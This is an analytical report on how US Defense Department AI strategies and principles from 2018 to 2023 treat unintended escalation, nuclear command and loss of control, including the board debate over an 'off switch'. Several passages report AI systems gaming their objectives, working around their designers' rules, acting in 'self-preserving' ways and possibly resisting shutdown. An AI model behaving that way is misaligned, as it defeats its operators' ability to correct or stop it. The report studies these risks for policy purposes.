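# Escalation, nuclear and loss-of-control risks in US defense AI documents, 2018 to 2023

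## The three risks and the documents examined

Between 2018 and 2023, the United States Department of Defense published strategies, principles and directives on artificial intelligence (AI). Its 2018 and 2023 AI strategies aimed to get the technology into the armed forces quickly. Other documents set out ethical principles and how to apply them, rules for autonomous weapons, and nuclear policy. The department has also been called the Department of War since 2025, but these documents use the older name.

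The push to adopt AI began shortly before the first strategy. In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to search drone video for signs of hostile activity, and in June 2018 it opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate such work. Unclassified spending on AI rose from just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $927 million in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress.

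Meanwhile, analysts outside the department were writing about three dangers: wars that start or widen by accident, AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and systems that people can no longer stop or correct. These dangers overlap because a weapon out of control can start a war, and a war between nuclear powers can become nuclear. They still need separate definitions because a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

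### Unintended escalation

Unintended escalation means that a crisis or war grows more violent than leaders on either side chose or expected. It can happen without computers. In the 2018 Breaking Defense interview *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig gave the example of 1914. Germany's mobilization plan was so intricate that when the Kaiser asked whether he could fight only Russia and not France, his generals said no.

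Automation adds speed. Suppose two countries, North and South, dispute a strait. Both patrol it with drones and warships, and both have automated their first responses to an attack because a missile can arrive before an officer finishes reading the alarm.

- **0 seconds.** A gust carries a Northern drone a few hundred meters over a line that Southern programmers entered as a boundary.
- **1 second.** A Southern frigate's defense system points its targeting radar at the drone.
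- **2 seconds.** Northern software registers the radar lock, which its programmers listed as a sign of imminent attack. It jams the radar and sends eleven nearby drones toward the frigate.
- **4 seconds.** The frigate's system has lost its picture on one side and has a dozen objects closing in. That matches its profile of a swarm attack, and it launches interceptors.
- **7 seconds.** A Northern shore battery detects the launches and fires anti-ship missiles.
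- **15 seconds.** The officers on watch, North and South, are still working out what the first alarm meant.
- **60 seconds.** A missile hits the frigate. Two governments now have a battle that neither ordered, and each has a record in which the other side moved first.

Each step followed a rule that looked prudent on its own. The violence came from how the two sides' rules interacted, not from hacking or a malfunction. Neither side could have tested for this, since rivals do not show each other their software.

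Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, offered a way to analyze such cases in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He wrote that control over an autonomous system depends on being able to predict what it will do in its surroundings and to correct it when it does something else. The damage it can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before a person can step in. In the strait, the task was lethal, prediction failed because the enemy controlled half of the interaction, and the fifteen seconds before a person could step in were too long.

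This kind of story has a real precedent in the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. US regulators traced the crash to an automated program that sold a large block of futures contracts in about 20 minutes, a sale that would normally have taken hours. High-frequency trading programs then reacted to the sale and to one another. Others dispute that account. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the futures traded, objected that the seller made up less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and in 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre's comparison depends only on the narrower claim that automated trading made the fall worse, and the main accounts agree on that.

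How the fall ended matters more for the military case. An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. This gave buyers time to place orders, and according to CME Group, the market then began to recover. Regulators later extended such "circuit breakers" to other parts of the market. Scharre pointed out that war has no arbiter to call "time out", so rival militaries would have to build their own circuit breakers.

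Rapid escalation of this kind, in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, is called a flash war. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research was using the term in 2017, and it reached a wider readership through Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), also by Scharre. *The Machine Beneath* (2018), by Price, Walker and Wiley, three serving US officers, extends the idea to an imagined war between the United States and China in which software only gives advice and leaders approve every attack. A fishing boat sinks a Chinese vessel, each side's system treats the other's precautions as preparations for a strike, and in less than two hours a limited nuclear exchange has killed millions. The officers argue that people who have learned to trust a system will follow it under pressure, much as drivers follow a map application.

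These arguments rest on analogy and fiction. Nobody had seen a flash war, and experiments on how AI systems behave in simulated crises came later. The case for taking the danger seriously in 2018 was that automatic defensive weapons, secret software and very short warning times already existed separately.

### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of an attack, support the President's decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. Governments have mostly shared the public's fear of a computer that launches missiles by itself. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic retaliation system late in the Cold War, but seems to have chosen a version that kept people involved.

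Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a paper for the research organization RAND, argued that AI could raise the risk even without controlling any nuclear weapons. One way is by improving targeting. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles on submarines and trucks so that enough would survive an attack to strike back. If AI helped an enemy find those missiles, or if their owners merely believed it could, the owners might feel pressed to use them before losing them. That would damage strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first or feels pressed to do so. Because belief alone can create this pressure, a capability that does not quite work can be as dangerous as one that does. Even a modest program can cause alarm. Geist and Lohn noted that the United States wanted to track the mobile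 launchers of minor nuclear powers, while Russia and China feared that the same technology would mature into a threat to theirs.

The other route is advice, since a system that assesses warnings or recommends a response shapes the decision even if a person makes it. Experts at Geist and Lohn's workshops disagreed about this. A proven system might reduce human error and make miscalculation less likely, but an enemy might also corrupt its training data or feed it false inputs. Others doubted that AI would be able to make such broad judgments well even by 2040.

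The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", meaning that a process cannot continue until a person acts. Scharre distinguished this from a human "on the loop", who supervises a system that carries on unless stopped, and a human "out of the loop", who cannot intervene in time. His example of the safeguard working is from September 26, 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass such reports to his superiors. He thought a first strike of only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

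Petrov had an independent reason to doubt the machine. Danzig objects in the Breaking Defense interview that most commanders, by contrast, now see a battle through screens, and that a person whose information all comes through the system is a poor check on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, weakens the check further. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore specifies who gives the order but does not ensure that this person has good grounds for it.

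### Two meanings of losing control

"Loss of control" can mean that an outsider, such as a hacker or an enemy, takes over a weapon system. It can also mean that the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Scharre's phrase, "loss of effective control", covers both, because he counted hacking among the causes of failure, alongside software errors and surprises in the environment. The two problems need different remedies, because encryption and cybersecurity keep intruders out but don't fix faults in the system's own behavior.

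*The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), a paper for defense planners from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, treated intrusion and unintended behavior as separate risks. It warned that weapons of one type share their code, so an attacker who can seize one drone may be able to seize every drone of that type. It also warned that software trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to raise a score, can do so in ways its designers never meant. In one experiment, a program steering a racing boat circled to collect bonus points and never finished the course. EFF added that researchers could not yet guarantee that such systems would always let their owners switch them off.

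Milder losses of control had already occurred without any intruder. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery picked up a false missile track, probably from electromagnetic interference. Its crew brought the launcher to "ready", unaware that in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire, and the battery fired and shot down an American F-18. This was the second friendly aircraft shot down by a Patriot in the campaign, out of eleven Patriot engagements in all. Both were unintended engagements, meaning uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Scharre took the crews' quick recovery of control as evidence for keeping people in the loop, because a fully autonomous battery might have gone on firing.

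Most defense writing of the time did not address the further possibility of a system that resists correction. Geist and Lohn described a "superintelligence" beyond human control but judged it of limited relevance to nuclear planning because it would transform everything else as well. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that experts generally expected human-level AI to be many decades away. The subject has since entered ordinary policy work, including another RAND publication, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

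### What officials could have read by 2018

All of these concerns were in print, in work addressed to the defense community, before the Pentagon released the public version of its first AI strategy. Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that technological superiority is not the same as security, because deterrence discourages attacks but does nothing to prevent accidents. Danzig expected that on a number of occasions the American security establishment "will lose control of what it creates", and saw "little and declining benefit" in having humans in the loop.

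Geist and Lohn based their paper on three workshops in 2017, the last of which included representatives of the Army, the State Department and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In August 2018, EFF advised militaries to keep machine learning out of target selection, fire control and most command roles for the near future, and to begin talks with rivals about automated systems that might trigger each other. These warnings rule out the explanation that nobody had yet thought of the risks, but they don't show that the strategy's drafters read or accepted them.

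### The documents and their legal force

| Date | Document | Issuer | Force | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (public summary February 2019) | AI Strategy | Department of Defense | Strategy | Speed up the adoption of AI |
| October 2019 | Recommended AI principles | Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers | Advisory | Propose ethical principles to the Secretary of Defense |
| February 2020 | AI Ethical Principles | Secretary of Defense | Department policy, set by memorandum | Adopt five principles for combat and other uses |
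| March 2021 | Final report | National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress | Advisory | Advise the President and Congress on competing in AI |
| June 2022 | Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway | Department of Defense | Implementation plan | Assign offices the work of applying the principles |
| October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | Department of Defense | Policy statement containing a declaratory pledge | Set out US nuclear policy and forces |
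| January 2023 (first version 2012) | Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* | Department of Defense | Binding within the department | Govern the design, testing, approval and use of such weapons |
| February 2023 (revised November 2023) | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | State Department, later joined by other governments | Pledge, not legally binding | Promote common norms among states |
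| November 2023 | Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy | Department of Defense | Strategy | Spread data and AI tools through the forces |

None of the nine documents is a statute, and a sentence about accidental war would carry very different weight in a directive than in a strategy. A strategy sets aims and priorities and shapes budgets, but an officer who neglects part of it has not broken a rule. A directive binds the military services and the department's other offices. It specifies who must review a weapon, what testing must show, and who may approve an exception, though the department's leaders can rewrite or waive it. An advisory report commits nobody until someone with authority adopts it. In a declaratory pledge, a government tells allies and rivals how it intends to behave. The pledge's value depends on whether they believe it, since no court or inspector enforces it and a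 later administration can drop it.

Some of the public texts are also summaries. The Congressional Research Service described the AI strategy as classified, and the Pentagon released a shorter public version in February 2019. The Nuclear Posture Review also has a classified version. The public texts show what officials were willing to put on record. An omission is only weak evidence that officials neglected a subject, because the full version, or an unpublished war plan or targeting procedure, may cover it at length.

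GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in March 2022 that nine of the Defense Department's AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the risks of adopting AI, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. The finding concerns AI risks in general and does not show what classified plans contain on escalation or nuclear command. But foreign governments and most of the people who build and operate these systems have only the published wording to go by, and safeguards an adversary does not know about cannot reassure it in a crisis.

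## The 2018 AI Strategy: accidents and miscalculation in a plan for speed

Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan approved the Pentagon's first AI strategy in June 2018. The full text is secret, but the Department of Defense released a 17-page public summary on February 12, 2019. Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, told reporters that "we do not have time to waste" and that perhaps the strategy's most central theme was "the need to increase the speed and agility" of AI delivery, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019).

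Safety was part of the plan from the beginning. In June 2018 Shanahan signed a memo creating the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office that would carry out the strategy. The memo's first paragraph called for "boldness and alacrity" along with a "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety", according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). The memo gave Deasy 30 days to propose the center's first projects, with work to begin within 90, but the strategy's public summary set no deadlines for its safety commitments.

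### The case for speed

The summary's main argument is that the United States had to adopt AI to keep its strategic position and win future wars, because China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI. The department wrote that these investments "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages". It warned that failing to adopt AI would leave the country with systems too outdated to defend it, weaken ties among allies, reduce access to markets, and put growing pressure on free societies. The summary has no corresponding list of risks from adopting AI too quickly.

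There is a serious case for putting the dangers in this order, because the department exists to deter war and a force that falls far behind may tempt a rival to attack. Larry Lewis of the research organization CNA told Breaking Defense that China was approaching AI the way the United States had approached going to the moon. But as Danzig argued the same year, a lead in technology does not prevent accidents, and rushing to keep the lead can make them more likely. The preference for speed has lasted, and the Department of War (2026) put its January 2026 AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance".

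Speed also shaped what the department wanted from its staff. It described a culture that "welcomes and rewards appropriate risk-taking" and learns by "failing quickly, early, and on a small scale". It did not define "appropriate", but both phrases come from the pages on recruitment and training, where the risk is that a project will fail. The department also expected the most important uses of AI to come from troops experimenting at the "forward edge", far from central offices and laboratories.

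This is sensible advice for software that predicts when a helicopter part will wear out, because a bad forecast does little harm and engineers can correct it. It helps much less in a case like the imagined strait, because no small trial can include a rival's secret software, so the first real test of how the two sides' systems interact would come in a crisis.

Decentralized experiments also make it harder to know which systems are in use. In March 2019, JAIC's first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (no relation to Patrick Shanahan), told senators that by one count the department had 511 projects with AI as their main focus in fiscal year 2018. He wanted to start by "getting our arms around" the coming year's projects, according to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2021).

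### Six promises on ethics and safety

Most of the summary's risk passages are in two pages headed "Leading in military ethics and AI safety". There the department promised six actions.

| Subject | What the department promised | Office named |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Consult experts and set out guiding principles for AI ethics and safety | None |
| Safer systems | Fund research into more reliable AI, consider how systems interact, and develop new ways to test them | None |
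| Explanation | Keep funding AI that can show users the basis of its outputs | DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency |
| Openness | Join an open, international research effort on AI safety and related topics | None |
| Guidelines | Promote military AI guidelines worldwide and build channels for talks between militaries | None |
| Civilians | Look for ways to use AI to reduce civilian casualties | None |

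None of the six has a deadline, a budget or a measure of success. For most of them, the department wrote only that "we" would act. The only binding rule in these pages is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, an existing policy that the department cited as an example of its guidance.

The most concrete promise concerns research. The department said it would fund work on systems that "have a lower risk of accidents", are harder to hack or deceive with false inputs, and "demonstrate less unexpected behavior". This covers both meanings of losing control, because outsiders can interfere with a system and a system can surprise its own operators. But the promise gives no baseline for "lower" or "less", so almost any improvement would meet it. Unexpected behavior is also a narrower problem than loss of control, because a system may surprise its operators and still stop when they switch it off.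 The summary does not mention stopping or overriding a system that misbehaves in the field.

In the same paragraph, the department promised to consider "emergent effects" that arise when two or more systems interact, which it said would often happen when AI entered military settings. This is the closest the summary comes to describing a flash war. However, it does not specify whose systems, and engineers can test two American systems together but not an American system with a Chinese one. The commitment is also weaker than the one before it, because the department promised to fund research on accidents but only to "consider" emergent effects.

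Earlier in the strategy, when describing JAIC's work, the department acknowledged that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error" into complex work. Its response was to bring research and operations closer together, so that lessons from users would reach researchers immediately. This is a good way to find faults that show up in daily use, but a poor way to find those that show up only in a war.

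Explainable AI partly addresses automation bias, because a person who can see why a system reached its conclusion has better grounds for doubting it. But explanations take time to read, so they could help a commander who has an hour to weigh a recommendation but not the officers in the strait, who had fifteen seconds.

The department presented all six actions as part of its commitment to "both near- and long-term AI safety" but defined neither term. AI researchers often used "long-term safety" for the problem of keeping future, far more capable systems under human control. None of the six actions deals specifically with such systems, so the department may have meant only that its research would continue for many years. General Shanahan's testimony supports this reading. He told senators that the algorithms then in use were "light years away" from Skynet, the rogue defense computer in the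 *Terminator* films. He said people seemed to see weapons with general intelligence as the worst case, but he thought in terms of "artificial narrow intelligence", software that handles a limited range of tasks.

### Whether "miscalculation" covers escalation

The words "nuclear", "escalation" and "escalate" do not appear in the summary. The closest language is in the promise of openness, where the department said that international research would "reduce the chance of misperception, miscalculation, or accidents". The reasoning seems to be that countries are less likely to misread each other or field unreliable systems if they study AI failures together and know how carefully the others test their systems.

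Miscalculation is an error of judgment, such as mistaking a military exercise for preparations to attack. It is a common route to unintended escalation and fits the imagined war in *The Machine Beneath*. Together with "misperception", "accidents" and "emergent effects", it covers most of the ways an unwanted clash could begin. The summary does not discuss how a first clash grows into a larger war or how the two sides could stop it, and it includes no military counterpart to the market's circuit breakers.

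The four terms do not cover one nuclear danger. If AI really did expose a country's mobile missiles, that country would be under pressure to use them early, and strategic stability could fail without anyone making a mistake. Openness about research would not help much, since it might only confirm the country's fear that its missiles were exposed.

The strategy does not discuss nuclear weapons, perhaps because nuclear policy has its own documents. It does not discuss escalation either, but there the same explanation is less convincing, because escalation can begin with conventional forces and with the decision aids for commanders that the department listed among its planned uses of AI.

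### Instability as something rivals cause

The Department of Defense used the word "destabilize" twice in the summary, both times to describe what investment by rivals could do to "the free and open international order". It named China and Russia the first time and referred to "adversaries and competitors" the second. That order is a broader idea than strategic stability and has more to do with rules and influence than with pressure to strike first. The department wrote that it would seek to use its own AI to advance "security, peace, and stability in the long run", but it did not consider anywhere in the summary whether American adoption might alarm a rival.

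Sam Bendett, a specialist on the Russian military at CNA, told Breaking Defense in 2018 that Russia would probably react to the creation of JAIC with "a certain degree of apprehension", mainly because JAIC might help the Pentagon draw on America's huge private investment in AI. Geist and Lohn had reported a more dangerous fear, about American missile tracking. Scholars of international relations call this pattern a security dilemma, in which each side arms to protect itself and the other sees a threat and does the same.

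If rivals are the only source of instability, faster American adoption of AI will always look like the remedy. This assumption also affects the promise of talks. The department listed "military-to-military dialogue" under advocating global guidelines, and said the purpose was to explain its vision of ethical and safe use to the widest possible audience. That wording could include China and Russia but doesn't name them. Talks about guidelines are also different from a channel for commanders to tell the other side during a crisis that a drone had strayed by mistake.

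### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's two jobs

The strategy gave JAIC four duties. The first was to deliver AI rapidly, and the third was to "facilitate" work in seven areas, including safety. The department wrote that the center would emphasize "near-term execution and AI adoption".

The argument for giving both jobs to one office is that systems are safest when their builders think about safety from the start. General Shanahan told reporters that officials considered human judgment, lawful use and accountability "from the day we start working on any project", according to FedScoop. But an office under pressure to deliver has a reason to hurry its own checks. Deasy said JAIC's success would depend on creating common tools and processes that helped the military services get started faster, and he did not mention accidents avoided or systems held back.

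Senator Mazie Hirono asked General Shanahan in writing who in the department was responsible for the ethical use of AI. He replied that the responsibility would be "widely shared across the Department", among developers, trainers, leaders and users, and that JAIC would play a central role in helping to write policy.

JAIC had 30 people in March 2019. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that its budget grew from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $278.2 million in 2021, but does not give a separate figure for safety. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Works on Guidance for AI Ethical Principles Implementation*, a small team at the center later ran pilot programs in ethics training, and the center's head of testing, Jane Pinelis, said her staff had tried to build ethics into every part of the testing process. In May 2021 a Department of Defense memo made JAIC the lead office for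 coordinating responsible AI, a clearer assignment than "facilitate". Less than a year later, the department was preparing to close the center and hand its work to a new Chief Digital and AI Officer.

The center's first projects carried little danger of starting a war. One predicted maintenance needs for H-60 helicopters, and another mapped wildfires and floods for rescue teams. General Shanahan also said the department was "nowhere close" to full autonomy. This is a fair defense of the summary's light treatment of escalation. But in the month he testified about those projects, Shanahan was already planning another for fiscal year 2020 that would focus on operations against "peer and near-peer competitors", where escalation matters most.

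### What became of the promises

In July 2018, the department asked the Defense Innovation Board to help draft ethical and safety principles by the end of that year, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Sets Big Goals for Its New AI Center* (2018). The principles were not ready when the summary came out. Deasy said setting up JAIC was too urgent to wait for them. The board delivered its recommendations in October 2019.

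Safety research was under way, much of it at DARPA. Peter Highnam, the agency's deputy director, showed senators a photograph of a panda that image-recognition software labeled a gibbon after researchers added a faint pattern of noise. He also showed them a stop sign that software read as a speed limit sign because of a small sticker. Highnam wrote that the ways AI fails were "poorly understood". One DARPA program, Assured Autonomy, was developing mathematical proofs and simulations to guarantee that learning systems would stay within safe limits in uncertain surroundings. The agency also had Danzig, a prominent critic, lead an ethics panel at its AI conference that month.

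It is hard to tell how much of this the strategy caused. In September 2018 the agency had announced its main AI campaign, worth more than $2 billion over several years, which included existing programs. Reliability and resistance to deception were two of the campaign's five areas, and Highnam gave no figure for their share of the money. The programs in his prepared statement aimed to make individual systems more capable, reliable or understandable. None dealt with opposing forces' systems reacting to each other, which "emergent effects" would have to include to cover flash war.

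There is less on record about talks. In his reply to Hirono, General Shanahan wrote that JAIC would work on international norms with "allies, partners, and international organizations", while "precluding unnecessary restrictions" on American AI. He did not mention China or Russia. Talks with allies can produce common standards, but the miscalculation that leads to war usually happens between rivals.

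GAO reviewed the strategy in March 2022 and gave it partial credit on risk because it listed AI-related risks without saying how to reduce or respond to them. GAO assessed the secret strategy and the public summary as one document, so the classified text lacked these measures too. The finding is limited because GAO was checking for risks to the strategy's own goals, and its public report does not list the risks it found. The secret version may therefore mention escalation, but by GAO's account it contains no plan for dealing with any risk it names.

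Officials gave GAO several explanations. Deasy's office had written the strategy before JAIC existed, and a JAIC official could not say why the strategy left out risks. A Navy official said the Navy's own AI plans omitted risk because the Navy had not yet fielded enough AI to have the data. Accidental wars are rare and very destructive, so officials would have to study them through war games and simulations before they had any data, rather than wait for experience as they could with frequent, minor failures.

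GAO made seven recommendations, and the department agreed to all of them. The first was to issue guidance so that future AI strategies would cover everything the auditors had looked for, including risk. GAO later closed that recommendation because the 2023 strategy, which replaced the 2018 strategy, included four principles from GAO's framework for responsible AI: data, governance, performance and monitoring. Risk management is part of the governance principle, but GAO did not mention risk when it explained why it closed the recommendation.

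A House committee had also asked GAO to examine what the department had done to study AI's effects and risks in the nuclear mission. GAO left that request out of this review and said it would address it separately.

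## The AI principles of 2019 and 2020: how the word "escalatory" was dropped

The Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to propose the ethical principles promised in its 2018 strategy. In *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2019) traced the request to a revolt at Google over Project Maven. Some 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and the company announced it would not renew the contract. The Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's engineers and wanted to show that it would use AI ethically.

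The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months on its AI principles. According to its final report, *AI Principles* (October 2019), the board consulted more than 100 experts, received almost 200 pages of public comments and tested the draft against realistic scenarios in a classified session. It settled on five principles. People should remain responsible for AI systems ("responsible"), and the Defense Department should avoid unintended bias ("equitable"). The department's experts should understand how the systems work ("traceable"), and each system should have a defined use and pass tests for that use ("reliable"). The fifth principle, "governable", deals with systems that go wrong after the military has fielded them, and is the only one in which the board mentioned escalation.

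### Three versions of one sentence

The board amended "governable" on the day it approved the report, and the Pentagon rewrote the sentence four months later.

| | Board's draft | Board's approved text, October 31, 2019 | Pentagon's text, February 24, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What systems should detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | Same as the draft | "unintended consequences" |
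| How to stop a deployed system | "disengage or deactivate" it | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "disengage or deactivate" it |
| Behavior that calls for a stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Same as the draft | "unintended behavior" |
| Strength of the commitment | Systems "should" have these abilities | Systems "should" have these abilities | The department "will" build them in |

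The draft wording comes from two news reports on the board's meeting, one by Breaking Defense and the other by Nextgov (*Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI*, 2019).

All three versions call for the ability to detect and avoid unintended effects and the ability to stop a system already in use. Breaking Defense pointed out that a system able to detect its own unintended effects would need an awareness of itself and its surroundings beyond any AI of the time. Stopping a system can take two forms. Deactivating a weapon switches it off, while a weapon that disengages could break off an attack and keep running. The board's glossary defines neither verb.

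### The argument over an off switch

Danny Hillis, a computer theorist on the board, objected to the draft at the October meeting. He said the AI systems he had built found "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them" and that some of their behavior was "self-preserving", according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. Defense Daily (2019) reported that Hillis wanted the board to state explicitly that a person must be able to deactivate every Pentagon AI system.

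Hillis was describing loss of control to the system itself, but something more modest than the rogue defense computer that General Shanahan had dismissed in his Senate testimony. Hillis had already seen this milder form in his own programs, which worked around their designer's rules without anything like general intelligence.

At least seven members of the Defense Innovation Board debated what its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) call the "off switch question". Schmidt proposed a compromise in which either a person or an automatic system could do the switching off. The board accepted it and approved the principles unanimously.

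The compromise included the word "human" but not the rule Hillis had asked for, because the "or" meant that a system with only an automatic cut-off would comply. VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon* left out the automated alternative and described the change as a requirement for "human disengagement". Michael McQuade, the board member who led the project, told Defense Daily and other reporters that the choice between person and machine was "probably not as relevant" as the ability to stop unintended behavior at all.

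The choice between a human and an automatic switch matters more than McQuade allowed, because the two protect against different dangers. The officers in the imagined strait had no time to press anything, so only an automatic cut-off could have helped. A person is more useful when a system drifts slowly away from its purpose, since an automatic monitor catches only what its designers thought to look for. Requiring both would have been safer where possible, but some systems, such as an undersea drone out of radio range, cannot receive a human command. Klare reported that the Arms Control Association had asked the board to require such systems to deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their operators. The board did not include loss of contact as a trigger in the principle.

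Milo Medin, a board member and Google vice president, told reporters that an automatic cut-off need not contain any AI. Ordinary software with fixed if-then rules could monitor the less predictable AI system, or hardware could make certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense compared this to the gear on early fighter planes that kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way.

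A simple device of this kind cannot learn to evade its own rule, which addresses part of Hillis's worry. But designers have to know in advance what to forbid. A pilot never wants to shoot off the propeller, but a frigate's captain sometimes wants to launch interceptors, and whether a launch is prudent or disastrous depends on what the other side is doing. According to Federal News Network, Medin expected the hardest questions in cyber operations, where systems are interconnected and engineers cannot limit the effects as they can in the physical world.

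### What the Pentagon changed

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the five principles on February 24, 2020. His statement in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* began with the need to "accelerate the adoption of AI" and then promised that the country's commitment to lawful behavior would not change. All five principles kept their names, but the wording under each name changed.

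General Shanahan attributed most of the differences to lawyers, who had made sure the language was appropriate for the department, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. He said the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's version and went further in one place. Under "traceable", the board had wanted "technical experts" to understand AI systems, and the Pentagon extended this to all "relevant personnel". Air Force Times noted that the Pentagon had also removed the "human or automated" compromise from "governable", a change it thought might be contentious. In that article, Shanahan gave no specific reason for dropping "escalatory", and his remark about lawyers is too general to establish one.

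Several other edits loosened the board's wording. Under "equitable", the department promised to "minimize" unintended bias where the board had written "avoid". Under "reliable", the department would test for "effectiveness" where the board had asked for "robustness", meaning that a system keeps working when conditions change or someone interferes with it. Under "responsible", the board had made people answerable for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their use, and the department left out "outcomes". The department's "will" is firmer than the board's "should", though partly because advisers can only recommend.

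Removing "escalatory" changes little in the principle's literal meaning, because unintended escalation is one kind of unintended behavior. The department also widened the first half of the sentence by replacing "harm or disruption" with "consequences". A rival putting its missiles on alert is a consequence even if nothing has yet been damaged.

A system can escalate a crisis while behaving exactly as its designers intended. The frigate in the strait launched interceptors, as programmed, at what matched its profile of a swarm attack. The launch was intended behavior, even though nobody intended the battle. Under the board's text, an officer or engineer could argue that this was "unintended escalatory" behavior and that the system needed a way to stop. Under the Pentagon's text, the system should still be able to detect and avoid the unintended consequence, but the requirement to disengage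 or deactivate less clearly applies.

The word "escalatory" could also have affected testing. Engineers can check for unintended behavior by comparing a system with its specification. To check for escalatory behavior, they must also consider how a rival would interpret what the system does, which a specification for the system alone will not contain. Engineers can still consider this under the adopted text, but the text no longer prompts them to.

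Without "human or automated," the Pentagon's sentence leaves open who or what does the stopping, as the board's draft had before Hillis objected. *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (Klare, 2020) summarizes the adopted version as saying that "human operators" must be able to disengage or deactivate systems. That is a natural reading, and perhaps what the department intended, but the adopted sentence does not specify human operators.

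Klare considered "governable" the only one of the five principles to address unintended and possibly lethal action by autonomous systems. In his earlier article, he had explained that it mattered so much to arms-control specialists because it affected whether commanders could prevent unintended escalation in a crisis, especially a nuclear one. The Pentagon removed the explicit reference to escalation from this principle, the only one that had included it.

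### The reasoning behind the missing word

The Defense Innovation Board had thought a good deal about escalation before it put the word "escalatory" in its *AI Principles*. A long supporting document warns, in a passage on "unintended escalation and speed", that accidents, unintended engagements and the interaction of tightly linked systems could lead to a "flash war". It cites Geist and Lohn's RAND paper and Danzig's *Technology Roulette*. The 2018 strategy may have been written without knowledge of this literature, but a year later the Pentagon's own advisers knew it and passed it on.

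The passage goes beyond the public summary of the 2018 strategy in two ways. The board referred explicitly to American systems "engaging adversary systems in greatly reduced time periods", a case that the department's promise about "emergent effects" had left open. It also named "time pressures on the development and deployment of poorly understood systems" as a possible cause of a flash war. The board was still cautious, listing escalation among the ways AI is "potentially" different from earlier technology and writing that escalation had been a challenge for older systems too.

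States show their intentions through threats, troop movements and exercises, which rivals have long practice in reading. The board also worried that signals involving AI might be harder to send and easier to misread, and that the victim of a digital attack might not know who was behind it. A government could then retaliate against the wrong country or mistake a test for an attack.

The Defense Innovation Board's most practical advice is in its discussion of "responsible", the principle that people should exercise appropriate levels of judgment. The board argued that judgment over the use of force includes deciding to use less of it or to back down. Leaders therefore need "off-ramps", political or diplomatic ways out of a worsening crisis, which take time to devise and communicate. Fast exchanges between opposing AI systems could use up that time.

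For systems with a foreseeable risk of unintended escalation, the board suggested borrowing the idea of circuit breakers from the stock market. It gave three military examples:

- limits on the type or amount of force a system may use
- separation of AI cyber systems from one another, so that trouble in one does not spread
- several layers of authorization for some operations

Suppose the Southern frigate could fire only four interceptors before an officer had to approve more. A false alarm would do less damage, and the Northern shore battery would have less to react to. But if the swarm were real, the ship could be lost because of the limit. An opponent who knows about the limit may also plan an attack that exceeds it. These are good reasons to set the limits carefully and discuss them with rivals, and they are why engineers cannot solve the whole problem alone.

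The board wrote that adequate testing of even the department's own layers of AI software as a whole "may in fact be impossible", because the combined systems could meet too many situations to try or simulate. Testing must be harder still when an enemy's systems are also involved.

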